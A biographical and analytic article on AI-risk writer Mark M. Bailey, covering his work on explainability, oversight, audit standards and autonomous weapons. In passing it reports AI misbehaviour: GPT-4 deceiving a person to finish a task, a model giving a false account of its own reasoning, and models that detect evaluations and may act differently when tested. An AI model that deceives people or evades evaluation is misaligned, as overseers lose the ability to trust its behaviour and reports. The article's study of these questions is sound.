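# Mark M. Bailey: career, turn to AI risk and philosophy, and collaborators

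## Education, government work and posts at the National Intelligence University

Mark M. Bailey is an American data scientist who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), especially in war and intelligence work. He worked on AI programs for the U.S. Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, then taught at the National Intelligence University (NIU), which the U.S. government ran for its intelligence staff. There he chaired the department of Cyber Intelligence and Data Science. By 2023 he was also publishing for readers outside government about AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain, autonomous weapons and, with the philosopher Susan Schneider, consciousness and physics. His book *Unknowable Minds* appeared in 2025. NIU ceased to be a separate university on July 1, 2026, and the public record does not show what happened to Bailey's post.

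Nearly everything public about Bailey's career comes from author notes and speaker biographies, each a few sentences long and most undated. Their wording is so alike that they probably go back to one text, presumably Bailey's own, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. He signs as "Ph.D.", but none of them gives the field of his doctorate or the university that awarded it. The field can't be inferred from his later job either. A vacancy notice at federalgovernmentjobs.us for a senior faculty post in cyber intelligence and data science required only a master's degree. It listed a doctorate as desirable, in physical science, engineering, computer science, mathematics or statistics. An engineering degree would fit Bailey's career, as would degrees in several other fields.

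### Government work and the Army Reserve

The earliest firmly dated account of Bailey's working life is the author note to his short paper *Understanding and Mitigating the Long-Term Risks of AI Operationalization*, which NIU published on March 1, 2023. According to the note, he had previously been a data scientist on several AI programs in the Department of Defense and the Intelligence Community (IC), the group of U.S. government agencies that collect and analyze intelligence. Most later biographies repeat this almost word for word, and none adds the name of a program, an agency or a year.

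Bailey's entry on a Homeland Security Today contributor page, *Dr. Mark Bailey and Kyle Kilian* (March 28, 2023), shows that he had seen government AI programs from the inside, but not which ones or whether any involved weapons. Secrecy is the obvious explanation, though perhaps not the full one. Kilian, his co-author, was then a serving intelligence officer, yet his entry on the same page states that he worked at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery and maps, and led a team bringing AI into the agency's methods. An intelligence employee could therefore be fairly open about an AI job, at least at that agency.

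He also served in the U.S. Army Reserve. He was a major, a mid-career officer's rank, in March and May 2023. Later biographies describe him only as an "officer", so it is unclear whether he was promoted. His branch, years of service and any deployments are not on record.

### The National Intelligence University

The Department of Defense chartered NIU in 1962. Its first name was the Defense Intelligence School, according to Wash100's *ODNI Absorbs National Intelligence University; Avril Haines Quoted*. For most of its history it belonged to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. By the time of Bailey's first dated paper there, it had moved to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the whole IC.

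The National Intelligence University was in some ways an ordinary small university. The Middle States Commission on Higher Education, which also accredits civilian universities such as Johns Hopkins, accredited it and reaffirmed the accreditation in 2019. It offered a graduate certificate, a one-year program for completing a bachelor's degree, and two master's degrees, for which students wrote theses.

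In its catalog for 2023–24, the National Intelligence University (2023) described its primary mission as teaching and research "at the classified level". Applicants had to be U.S. citizens and either members of the armed forces or civilian employees of the federal government. Contractors could not attend unless they were also in the reserves or the National Guard. All applicants also needed an active Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information (TS/SCI) clearance when they applied. Top Secret is the highest of the three U.S. classification levels. SCI is material from sensitive sources and methods, which agencies keep in separate compartments, so a Top Secret clearance alone does not give access to it. According to the publisher's note on Bailey's March 2023 paper, NIU is the only university cleared to the TS/SCI level throughout.

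Most of the students were working officials. NIU had 802 students in the academic year 2022–23, and 77 percent studied part-time, at the main campus in Bethesda, Maryland, or at outlying centers such as Fort Meade and Quantico. In 2025–26, the last year under the old name, the Army sent the most bachelor's students, the Air Force sent the most master's students, and the DIA had the most certificate recipients, according to National Defense University's *Students*. Former students include a Director of National Intelligence and directors of the CIA, according to Intelligence Community News' *National Intelligence University joins ODNI*. The 99 full- and part-time teachers came from ODNI, the military, the agencies and industry, so Bailey's move from government data science to teaching was normal there.

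NIU divided its teaching between a College of Strategic Intelligence, which taught regional and strategic subjects, and a School of Science and Technology Intelligence. The school's master's degree had five concentrations, two of which, Cyber Intelligence and Data Science in Intelligence, match the name of Bailey's department. Broadly, the first covers what foreign states and criminals do in computer networks, and the second covers extracting useful findings from more data than analysts could read.

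NIU listed AI and machine learning among the intelligence challenges its students should understand. It also expected every graduate to be capable of "ethical reasoning", but defined this as evaluating information so that judgments are rational, well supported and objective, which is closer to good analytic practice than to the moral philosophy of machines. Better evidence that people at NIU studied AI safety comes from Kilian, who took a degree there and worked on AI futures and the control problem (in Bailey's use, our inability to influence the behavior of AI systems that can do many kinds of task). NIU also held an AI Safety Symposium in June 2023, at which Bailey spoke.

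### Titles, 2023 to 2026

Bailey's start date at NIU is unknown. By March 1, 2023, he was chair of the department and co-director of the Data Science Intelligence Center, and the author note to his *Could AI be the Great Filter* (2023) gives the same two titles that May. The paper, on whether AI might be what stops civilizations from spreading through the galaxy, also lists him as a senior fellow working on complexity, AI and risk at Florida Atlantic University's Center for the Future Mind, which Schneider directs. He thanks her in a footnote for comments on the draft.

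The later sources are undated, so their order has to be inferred from Bailey's job titles. His contributor profile at The Conversation, a site where academics write for the general public, calls him a "faculty member", chair and co-director, which suggests 2023 or soon after. IAI's *Mark Bailey*, a speaker page at a British organizer of philosophy debates, lists him as director, no longer co-director, of the Data Science Intelligence Center. Closer To Truth's *Mark Bailey on Morality in the Age of AI*, an interview page of an American series on science and philosophy, also calls him director, and adds that he is an associate professor, the middle of the three usual American professorial ranks. Both titles also appear in Inkandescent's *Ep7*, a podcast page that presents *Unknowable Minds* as his new book and so probably dates from around 2025. He may already have been an associate professor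 when The Conversation listed him as a "faculty member".

His latest titles seem to be those in Closer To Truth's *Mark Bailey* and in *Mark Bailey* on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers. Both list him as an associate professor, chair of the same department, and director of a Biological and Computational Intelligence Center. No biography lists him as director of both centers at once. The old center may have been renamed, or he may have left it to start the new one. Either way, the change from "data science" to "biological and computational intelligence" fits the turn in his publications towards minds and consciousness.

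### Secret work and open scholarship

NIU teachers could discuss current intelligence in class with people who worked with it professionally, but when they published openly, they wrote for readers without clearances. The university committed to promoting both classified and open-source research, and its values included academic freedom, including the freedom to take up "significant and controversial questions". Its publication procedures and its policy on not attributing remarks made in class set limits. So did the standard nondisclosure agreement for compartmented information, which requires people who sign it to submit writing that might touch on such material for review before they publish.

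Bailey's March 2023 paper appeared in Research Shorts, a series NIU published to start conversations in the IC. According to the publisher's note, the Shorts are not finished intelligence, the IC has not coordinated them, and the opinions are the author's alone. Bailey could therefore tell the agencies, in a publication of their own university, that their rule of keeping a person in charge of AI decisions would not hold up in the long run. NIU's decision to publish the paper is evidence of some academic freedom but not that anyone at ODNI agreed with him, although reports that introduce him by his title can easily give that impression.

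The early papers rely on public sources rather than secret knowledge. All forty endnotes of the Great Filter paper cite public material, including NASA pages, philosophy books, a forecasting website and OpenAI's published safety report on its GPT-4 model. The sources for the Research Short include a *Wired* article and a Twitter account. Readers can check these arguments as they would any academic's. Bailey's years on government programs may have made him more worried than the public evidence alone would have, but he does not appeal to that experience in either paper.

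The most visible recognition of this work came from Homeland Security Today, a trade news site for security officials and contractors, which named Bailey one of its fifty "Trailblazers" of 2023. Its profile, *Mark Bailey*, credits him with helping decision-makers understand how unpredictable new technologies are, and quotes from his remarks at the June symposium. The site, which had published his article with Kilian earlier that year, honored him for explaining a risk to officials, not for a research result. Bailey also has a mentor page at the Foresight Institute, a California nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies. The page is undated, but it still lists him as "co-director", which suggests that it dates from the same early period.

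### The merger of 2026

NIU changed hands twice in about five years. In December 2019 Congress started its transfer from the DIA to ODNI, which took effect on June 20, 2021. The transfer was meant to turn a school that one agency had run for 59 years into the university of the whole IC. In August 2025 ODNI decided to close NIU as a separate university, as part of a plan to shrink ODNI itself. On March 11, 2026 the Secretary of War approved NIU's return to the department that had founded it, the Defense Department, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. NIU told prospective students in *Start Your Journey Today* that the transition would take considerable planning. On June 30 the National Defense University (2026) announced that NIU, now called the National Intelligence College, would become its sixth college the next day.

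The institution came back smaller, as far as the figures can be compared. National Defense University's *National Intelligence College* lists 372 students, 77 faculty and staff and an annual budget of $32 million. The 802 students in 2022–23 were counted over a whole academic year, while the newer figure may be a snapshot, so enrollment may have fallen by less than the difference between the two. The drop in staffing is harder to attribute to counting methods, because NIU had 99 teachers in 2023, excluding other staff.

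The public record does not show whether Bailey is one of the 77. The college names only one leader, interim chancellor Brian Mansfield, who is also the National Defense University's chief of staff. PhilPeople has publications by Bailey from 2026 and still lists him as an associate professor at the National Intelligence University (NIU), which no longer exists under that name. He held his chairmanship and directorship at NIU, and no announcement shows that he holds either post at the new college.

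## How Bailey began writing on AI risk

Bailey's public writing about AI risk goes back at least to June 2021, when Homeland Security Today ran his opinion piece *Why Strong Artificial Intelligence Weapons Should Be Considered WMD* (weapons of mass destruction). In August 2022 the site published an article he wrote with Kyle Kilian about AI in critical systems such as power grids and military networks. That November, Bailey, Kilian and Christopher Ventura posted a survey of expert opinion on how advanced AI might develop. Bailey's Research Short of March 2023 is the best place to start, because it sets out the argument behind most of his early work in about six pages.

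### The argument of the Research Short

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define AI as the study and construction of rational agents. Bailey adopts their definition and takes "rational" to imply an agent capable of reason and intent, which is to say a mind. The only minds people know well are human. Humans share emotions, facial expressions and a long evolutionary history, so they can usually guess what another person will do, and they make the same kind of guess about machines. Bailey calls this anthropomorphic bias.

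To show how wrong the guess can be, he replaces "mind" with a wider term, "optimizer", meaning a system that drives toward particular outcomes, given its constraints and starting conditions. Natural selection is an optimizer because it pushes species toward greater fitness, but it is not a mind. Human minds make up only a small part of the set of all optimizers. Einstein and the village idiot seem far apart on the everyday scale of intelligence, but the difference between them is negligible within this larger set. AI systems fall outside the human part of the set, so experience with people is a poor guide to them.

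Bailey derives the explainability problem from this gap. The problem is that we can't give reasons for an AI system's decision as we can for a person's. A neural network passes its input through layers of functions, and training adjusts millions of parameters to reduce the network's errors, much as fitting a line to data adjusts a slope and an intercept. A human driver might have to choose between hitting a child who has run into the road and crashing, perhaps injuring everyone in the car. The driver can explain the choice afterwards, and a jury can judge the explanation. If a neural network is driving, we can inspect only its parameters, and nobody can tell from them why it made its choice.

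The alignment problem is our inability to ensure that an AI system's behavior fits human ethical standards. Designers can write rules in advance or train a model on many people's answers to moral dilemmas, but cultures disagree about ethics, and people struggle to justify their own moral decisions. Bailey adds a second difficulty, which he calls mesa-optimization. An optimizer inside a larger optimizing environment may settle into a state that is not the best for that environment.

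Bailey, who keeps bees according to his profile at The Conversation, uses a beehive as his illustration. Natural selection is the outer optimizer. An efficient hive has one fertile queen, and her daughters, the workers, raise her young. But workers sometimes lay eggs, which hatch into drones, males whose only role is to mate with queens from other hives. Extra drones use up the hive's resources, and a worker with sons has an incentive to protect them over the queen's offspring. The hive becomes less efficient and tends to stay that way, because the new state is an equilibrium. An AI system might likewise settle into behavior that its programmers did not intend and cannot easily undo.

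The egg-laying worker bee doesn't quite fit the term "mesa-optimizer." In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) define a mesa-optimizer more narrowly, as a trained model that is itself an optimizer, with an objective that may differ from the one its training rewarded. They borrow an example from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, in which evolution selects for genetic fitness while humans pursue pleasure and avoid pain. The worker has no such mismatched goal. Drones hatch from unfertilized eggs, so a worker shares half her genes with a son but only a quarter with a brother, and natural selection can favor her laying eggs. The hive suffers because the worker's genetic interests conflict with the colony's. Bailey also writes in the Research Short that AI systems in general are mesa-optimizers, but on the narrower definition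 that is true only of models that have learned to optimize.

The control problem arises with AI systems that can do many kinds of task. To explain it, Bailey turns to a scheme that the mathematician Warren Weaver published in 1948. Weaver called some systems simple, such as two bodies attracting each other by gravity, whose paths an equation can predict. Others show disorganized complexity. Nobody can track every ball on a crowded billiard table, but statistics can give the probable outcome. Between the two lies organized complexity, where a system has too many parts to calculate, but the parts form structured, interacting hierarchies, so averages mislead. Such a complex system may absorb one shock and break under another. A part that holds firm can leave another part exposed, and the failure can spread until the whole system shifts into a new state. (Bailey calls this cascade "antifragility",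 an odd choice, because Nassim Nicholas Taleb, whom he cites for it, uses the word for things that gain from disorder.)

Bailey puts AI in Weaver's middle category and cites two surprises as evidence. The image model DALL-E 2 produced pictures of a grotesque woman, and a chatbot built on the language model GPT-3 encouraged a patient to commit suicide during a controlled test for medical use. He argues that nobody could have predicted either from the model's parameters. The examples show that surprises happen, but not how often. Each also involves a single model, while he worries mainly about systems of many models. He expects intelligence agencies to use AI at several levels until they have "a complex system of complex systems", an early form of the "megasystems" he later wrote about.

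That prospect led Bailey to question the agencies' rule that a person must be in or on the loop for every AI decision. Bailey (2023) explains the two phrases in *Why humans can't trust AI*, a September article for The Conversation. In the loop means that the system recommends an action and a person must start it. On the loop means that the system can act by itself, but a person watches and can interrupt or change what it does. In the Research Short, he accepted that the rule could work for tools that do one task, but argued that people will not keep up once fast, general systems interact with each other.

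He therefore asked the agencies to make sure they understood how an AI system reaches decisions before they deployed it. If neural networks are as opaque as he says, that condition would rule out many of the systems the agencies wanted, and he does not say whether he would accept that. By 2025 he was arguing that some AI decisions cannot be explained even in principle, which makes the condition even harder to meet. He also doubts that treaties or export controls can stop the spread of AI the way they do with nuclear technology, because anyone with some coding knowledge and a powerful enough computer can use the algorithms. He calls instead for international norms that would severely restrict dangerous uses, but he does not explain how governments would check that others were following them.

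Many of these ideas come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Five of the 29 endnotes cite his two chapters in a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks. Bailey takes anthropomorphic bias, the map of optimizers and the contrast between capability and motive from those chapters. In a footnote he recommends Susan Schneider's book *Artificial You* (2019) on what it means to have a mind, so he was reading her work before the first dated paper that names him as a fellow at her center. His own contribution was to combine these ideas with Weaver's and apply them to a rule that his readers in the agencies worked under.

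### Does an AI system have motives?

Bailey writes that capability and motive are distinct in a human driver. The driver is able either to hit the child or to crash, and chooses between them for a reason, such as keeping injuries low. He argues that an AI system cannot have a motive separate from its capability, because it is driven by learned parameters, not intent. He therefore rejects predictions that advanced AI "will be friendly" or "will destroy humanity". His claim about AI motives has become much easier to test since 2023.

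*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports his view. According to the paper, a language model minimizes prediction error and has no preferences or motivations of its own, and training on human feedback teaches it to behave as if it had preferences without creating any inner state that resembles a desire.

But behaving as if one had preferences may be enough to matter. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025), Bailey and his co-authors note that fine-tuning, a further round of training, can reverse a model's safety training. The model's readiness to use its skills for harm can therefore change while the skills themselves stay roughly the same.

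Researchers now study the tendencies directly. *Mind the Gap* (2026) treats risk as depending on a model's propensities, including its goals and values, as well as its capabilities. It cites Mazeika and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that language models develop coherent value systems as they grow larger. They relied on the preferences models stated when asked. Models' choices can differ from their stated preferences, so later researchers have studied what models choose in detailed scenarios. For *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers had models rate their motivation before and after each task and choose between pairs of tasks, and also recorded the models' effort and performance.

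Such measures can reveal a stable pattern without revealing an intention behind it. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) warns that several incompatible accounts of a model's inner workings can fit the same outputs, so an output that looks like deception doesn't prove intent. Bailey's claim is still defensible if "motive" means a conscious intention, but it is wrong if "motive" means a consistent tendency that can change while capability stays the same. The tendency is what matters for predicting harm. Bailey had come close to this view himself in 2022, when he and Kilian wrote in *Artificial Intelligence, Critical Systems, and the Control Problem* that AI agents are "goal-directed entities" that may develop harmful subgoals.

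### Can human oversight last?

The answer depends on what counts as oversight. Bailey is plainly right that no person can approve each decision when a network of AI systems makes thousands a second. On-the-loop supervision can last longer, but only if the supervisor notices a mistake in time to stop it. People can also keep control at a higher level, by deciding where to use a system, what it may access or change, and when to switch it off. They don't necessarily lose this control when they lose control of individual decisions.

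The research literature has not settled how far the loss could go. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, describe the idea that AI could escape human control as highly contested. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 security professionals for *AI and the Future of National Security*. Its *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. The survey measured opinion, not how well human supervisors perform as systems speed up. According to Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"*, supervisors could fail even while they keep their formal authority, if the people able to understand and question the whole system are sidelined or lose their skills.

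Bailey has since shifted from doubting oversight to designing for it. In *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*, a later column for Homeland Security Today, he writes that perfect control is unattainable and that the goal should be resilience, so that errors do limited damage and recovery is quick. He recommends manual overrides, independent monitoring, deliberate attempts to break the system, and detailed logs, and says an operator must be able to "override machine speed when it matters". (The author note gives his rank as lieutenant colonel, so the Army Reserve had promoted him since 2023.) He does not fully answer his earlier objection. In his example, an AI system cuts power to a region because it has calculated that this is best, and sets off further failures. An override would help only if the operator realized quickly enough that the calculation was wrong.

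### Kilian, Ventura and the survey of AI futures

Kilian was Bailey's closest collaborator in these years. According to RAND, the research organization he later joined, he holds a master's degree in data science and cyber intelligence from NIU. The subject matches the name of Bailey's department, so Bailey may well have taught him, though no source confirms this. Ventura worked at NIU's Center for Intelligence in Extremis.

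In their 2022 article, Bailey and Kilian told homeland security officials that the danger is an AI system that does harm while following its objective exactly, not one that disobeys. For example, a system tasked with keeping several cities supplied with power might adopt the subgoal of diverting power from other places. They also warned that groups of AI agents can fail in ways that no single agent would, and cited earlier work on this by David Manheim, who later became Bailey's co-author.

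In the survey study, Kilian and colleagues tried to map such risks systematically. They divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as how soon advanced AI arrives, how fast it improves and who builds it, and gave each dimension three or four possible conditions. Picking one condition from every dimension gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰, or 15,116,544, combinations. (They report 47 conditions, but their table of results lists 46, which is also the number implied by the calculation above.) They then asked experts to rate each condition's likelihood and its impact on security and stability, removed contradictory pairs, and grouped the rest into scenarios.

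Kilian and colleagues approached AI companies, academics, risk analysts and online forums, and received 79 completed surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact. Respondents gave the highest impact scores, out of 100, to a "fast takeoff", meaning a sudden jump in AI capability (88), an AI arms race (86) and AI that seeks influence (84). The highest likelihood score went to advanced AI being developed in the United States or Europe (78). Technical failure as the dominant risk and misalignment with human goals both scored 74 for likelihood, while fast takeoff scored only 45. Kilian and colleagues took this last result, together with a low score for advanced AI in the hands of one small group, as a sign that researchers were finding flaws in the standard risk scenario of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bailey had co-written this challenge to one part of Yudkowsky's thinking a few months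 before he relied on other parts in the Research Short.

Kilian and colleagues describe the survey's scores as percentages, but the three options for when advanced AI will arrive score 42 (under 20 years), 66 (20 to 40 years) and 43 (over 40 years), a total of 151. Respondents rated each option separately, so these scores rank the options and are not probabilities. The correlations between dimensions, some above 0.99, are also hard to interpret. The researchers calculated them by averaging all the conditions in a dimension, including opposites such as fast and slow takeoff, so a respondent who gave high scores to everything would raise every average at once. In an online comment, Kilian called the survey "rather ambiguous" and said it was his first.

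The journal *Futures* published the study in August 2023. It is more useful as a checklist of what could vary than as a forecast. A newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has a stronger design. Of its 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. They rated only the areas they knew and estimated how likely different levels of harm were over five years.

### The AI Safety Symposium

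On June 21 and 22, 2023, Bailey brought 65 experts from universities and the intelligence agencies to Washington for the first AI Safety Symposium of National Intelligence University (NIU). The main public account is NIU's *Academia and Intelligence Community Discuss AI Safety* (2023), a short news report that gives each speaker a few sentences.

The economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University argued that much of the fear of AI is fear of the unknown or the "other". He said that AI systems are in a sense our descendants because humans make them, and that we should not treat them as a rival faction. Some people disagreed, and a lively discussion followed, but the report does not include a direct reply from Bailey.

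Hanson's argument doesn't affect much of Bailey's case, since a power grid controller can cause a disaster without being anyone's rival. But it does apply to the map of optimizers. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they are not random picks from all possible optimizers and may be closer to us than the map suggests. Bailey came closest to answering this three months later, when he wrote that people can largely predict each other because they share the human experience, and that this doesn't extend to AI "even though humans created it". He didn't explain why learning from human writing would not narrow the gap.

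In the same article he argued that trust requires predictability and ethical motivation, and that AI lacks both. Scientific American reprinted it that October as *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works*. A parody on Stephen Downes's blog, *Why humans can't trust humans* (2023), repeats the article with "human" in place of "AI". It makes the serious objection that nobody can inspect the connections in a driver's brain either, and that the driver may have made up the reasons they give after the fact. Bailey could reply that juries have long experience of judging human excuses. But that reply relies on familiarity and a record of past behavior, and an AI system could build up a record too.

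Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who had also worked in the intelligence agencies, turned the symposium to harm that AI was already causing, such as accidents with autonomous vehicles and biased decisions about people. She wanted "more emphasis on practical steps" toward trustworthy systems. In his recorded remarks, Bailey looked further ahead. He and Schneider discussed a case in which OpenAI's model GPT-4 had deceived a person to complete a task, which the report presents as a failure of alignment. Bailey said the time to work on alignment was now, because it would get harder as systems became more general and more involved in daily life. The two positions are compatible, since better testing would help with both kinds of harm, but work on one competes with work on the other for money and attention.

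### Audit standards boards

Bailey's work with Manheim combined the two concerns. Manheim, a researcher at the Technion in Israel, wrote the first draft of their paper with help from Mikhail Samin. Bailey was one of three co-authors who then contributed ideas and revisions, so the paper is only partly evidence of his own views. The collaboration may have come about through Kilian. Two of the other co-authors worked at the Transformative Futures Institute, where Kilian was once deputy director, according to Foresight Institute's *Kyle Kilian*.

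An AI audit examines a system, or the company that makes it, for safety, fairness and compliance with standards. Manheim and colleagues argue that fixed standards for such audits go out of date too fast. ChatGPT changed its underlying model and gained image features within a year, and larger models can acquire abilities that nobody predicted. Users also find new ways to run old models. In early 2023 a program called AutoGPT made text models carry out multi-step plans, a risk that no internal audit had tested for. Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous when other technology, such as software for designing biological molecules, improves.

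Manheim and colleagues find audits by the developer insufficient, mainly because the company controls both the questions and what happens to the answers. They write that a business would look ridiculous if it refused an outside audit because it had checked its own accounts, and that one that set its own accounting standards would be no better. Without outside input, internal audits easily become "safety-washing", a show of safety for the public. They can also become a development tool, where engineers fix each failure and test again until the model passes, and nobody outside learns that it failed. A financial auditor, by contrast, reports a serious misstatement even after the company has corrected it. Repeated training against simple tests could even teach a model to pass them by deception. Manheim and colleagues would keep internal audits but add independent auditors who must report failures.

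The proposed AI Audit Standards Board would write standards for those auditors and keep revising them. Its closest precedent is the board that sets U.S. accounting standards and issues guidance when new questions arise. The AI board would rely on general principles, such as openness about how a company trained a model, with adaptable rules beneath them. Its standards would cover the system, the company's management and the particular use, so a model that designs dental implants would face stricter checks than one that makes content for games. Some audits would take place during training.

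The preprint of *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) called creating auditing standards "actively harmful", while the published version says only that current approaches "can be". The change makes the argument more coherent, since the board's job would be to create standards. Manheim and colleagues leave the board's funding, structure and powers to companies, auditors and governments, and they concede that it would not by itself prevent regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the body meant to oversee it. The board would also need the industry's cooperation to work, which makes capture more likely. Manheim and colleagues do not show that it could revise its standards as fast as companies release models.

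The idea has gained supporters, but no institution has been created to carry it out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a body with stronger powers, which would accredit auditors of the most advanced AI systems and could fine them or withdraw their credentials. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on audits of whole AI systems, found that more than 66 percent of the audits were still concepts or proposals and that over half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role.

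## Unknowable Minds and the argument that AI cannot be fully explained

In *Unknowable Minds: Philosophical Insights on AI and Autonomous Weapons* (Imprint Academic, 2025), Bailey argues that people may never fully understand how AI systems reach decisions, and that states should therefore resist the pressure to race for them. In a later paper, he goes further and argues that some AI decisions have no explanation.

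### The book and its reviewers

The book has six chapters and about 50,000 words. In a review for the Military Writers Society of America, also titled *Unknowable Minds*, Kauffman (2025) says Bailey wrote it for people "who may not be AI practitioners" and wanted them to see the risks of AI as risks of a complex system. Bailey explains his ideas largely through examples. The first chapter introduces Titan Mind, a fictional AI system that protects a nation's security. In a simulated attack it acts unpredictably, because neither historical precedent nor a human urge for revenge constrains it. The second chapter returns to honeybees, which Bailey had used in the Research Short, to explain emergence, in which a whole system behaves in ways that none of its parts does alone. Later chapters cover the spread of AI weapons and proportionality, the rule that an attack must not harm civilians out of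 proportion to its military value.

Bailey's central claim is that AI systems and people solve the same problems in different ways. A general who knows Titan Mind's goal may still be unable to guess how it will reach it, and one unexpected step can set off others. Bailey therefore writes that people must understand "the nature of AI unpredictability" before they integrate AI broadly into warfare. That condition is milder than the book's title suggests, because commanders could learn when a system tends to surprise them, and how badly, without being able to explain each surprise.

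Bailey closes with advice about motives more than law, urging people to "abandon our inclination to seek greater technology simply for its own sake" and to stop giving in to global competition. He compares the moment to the arrival of nuclear weapons. He argues that once states have weapons that run entirely on AI, they will not be able to go back.

Reviewing *Unknowable Minds* for Air University Press, Captain Ethan McGraw of the U.S. Air Force calls its nuclear comparison extremely useful and praises Bailey's plain explanations and his mix of philosophy, computer science and military ethics. But he thinks officers and policymakers may find some passages too abstract, and that scientifically minded readers may want more evidence on AI consciousness and the unknowability of machine intentions. The request for more evidence is a serious criticism, though McGraw makes it gently, because unknowability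 is the book's main thesis. Kauffman praises the clear account of the different degrees of human control over weapons and finds no fault with the argument, though she notes that Bailey chose not to list his academic credentials. Neither reviewer compares his claims with research on how neural networks work.

### Weak and strong inexplainability

Bailey (2023) ended his article on trust in AI with the hope that more research would clarify the problem. His paper on inexplainability challenges the assumption behind that hope. PhilPeople lists the paper above the book, so it probably came later. Bailey writes that researchers generally treat opacity as a technical obstacle and assume that enough data, enough computing power or better methods would recover the explanation. He accepts this for weak inexplainability, where an explanation is possible even if nobody has it yet, but not for strong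 inexplainability, where no explanation is possible even in principle.

Suppose that an army's image-recognition system mistakes a farm truck for a missile launcher. Engineers edit the picture and find that the error disappears whenever they remove the snow around the truck. They then find that most of the launchers in the training images stood in snow. The mistake is weakly inexplainable, meaning that it looks senseless at first but has a reason that people can find, understand and correct.

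A clear case of strong inexplainability is easier to construct hypothetically. Suppose an alarm system reads 20 yes-or-no sensors, which have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. Its designer tossed a coin for each combination to decide whether the alarm should sound, and recorded the results in a table. Almost every table made this way has no description much shorter than the table itself. If someone asks why the alarm sounded for one combination, even an engineer who traced every step could truthfully answer only that the table has "alarm" in that row.

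Bailey's earlier work suggests why he thinks real AI systems produce such cases. In a complex system, a decision may depend on so many interacting parts that no small group of them explains it. A full record of the calculation would be accurate but too long to understand, and any summary short enough to follow would leave out something important. *From Apophatic Interpretability to Accountable Explainability* (2026) similarly argues that opacity is a structural feature of complex models and can prevent people from understanding a system even when they know every detail of it.

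Unlike the coin-toss table, which contains no pattern, a trained network that does well on new cases must have picked up some regularity in the world. Bailey must therefore also claim that some of what a network learns is beyond what any person could follow. It also matters whether he means a person working alone or one with powerful software, since their limits could be very different.

### What interpretability research has found

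Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, have access that no psychologist has had. They can read every parameter of a network, rerun the same decision as often as they like, and change one part at a time to see what happens. The philosophers Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argued in 2021 that no degree of complexity makes a phenomenon unexplainable. In their view, a very complicated explanation may be hard to understand but is still an explanation. American Scientist's *Escaping AI's Magic Black Box* (2025) presents scientific explanation as a way to understand language models. AI may also help people with this work. United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* argues that an AI system powerful enough to make consequential decisions is also powerful enough to scrutinize them.

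Some of the best evidence comes from tracing single decisions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model ran two calculations in parallel, one estimating the sum and the other working out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. It combined the results to get 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the standard school method of carrying the one.

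This supports Bailey's claim that AI systems and people solve the same problem differently, and it shows that a model's own account of its reasoning can be false. But it counts against the word "unknowable", since the researchers found the model's method. They reported that their technique gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The other cases may have had explanations that the technique missed, or none that a person could follow, and the failures alone can't show which.

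Mathematical proofs come closer to supporting Bailey's claim that AI cannot be fully explained "in principle". *The Explainability Trilemma* describes a proof that no explanation can be both simpler than a model and perfectly faithful to it for every possible input. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves a related result, that an AI system and its explanation cannot meet a set of four conditions together. But explaining one decision requires far less than perfect fidelity across all inputs. The snow explains the false report of a launcher, even though it does not explain how the same system recognizes ships. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard separates two kinds of opacity and traces each to a different property of the networks, so a method that reduces one may do little to reduce the other.

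Some models are becoming harder to judge by their behavior. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model acts differently when it suspects a test, its good behavior in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. That strengthens the practical case for Bailey's caution, but it isn't evidence of strong inexplainability. The institute could count these cases only because it could still detect the model's suspicion, and even a model that concealed its reasons would still have them.

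Bailey's strong claim is hard to test because failing to find an explanation doesn't prove that none exists, but evidence could still count against it. If skeptics chose several hundred decisions in advance that looked impossible to explain, and researchers then found reasons a person could follow for nearly all of them, strong inexplainability would be rare at most. Those reasons would have to predict what the model does in similar new cases, and changing the matching parts of the network would have to change the decisions as expected. The success rate that Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025 was far lower, but none of the results above establishes a strongly inexplainable decision in a working system.

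### Autonomous weapons and the UN decision

Bailey's argument about weapons does not depend on strong inexplainability. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, defines opacity partly by whether the person responsible can follow the steps from input to output soon enough. Even if an explanation is possible, an officer who has seconds to approve a strike cannot use one that would take a research team a month.

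Armies could instead accept an opaque weapon if it chose the right targets often enough in trials. But trials cover only the conditions the testers thought of, and an enemy will look for others. Weapons built on advanced language models have a further problem, since a model may behave differently when it detects a test, though this probably doesn't apply to a simple network that recognizes tanks.

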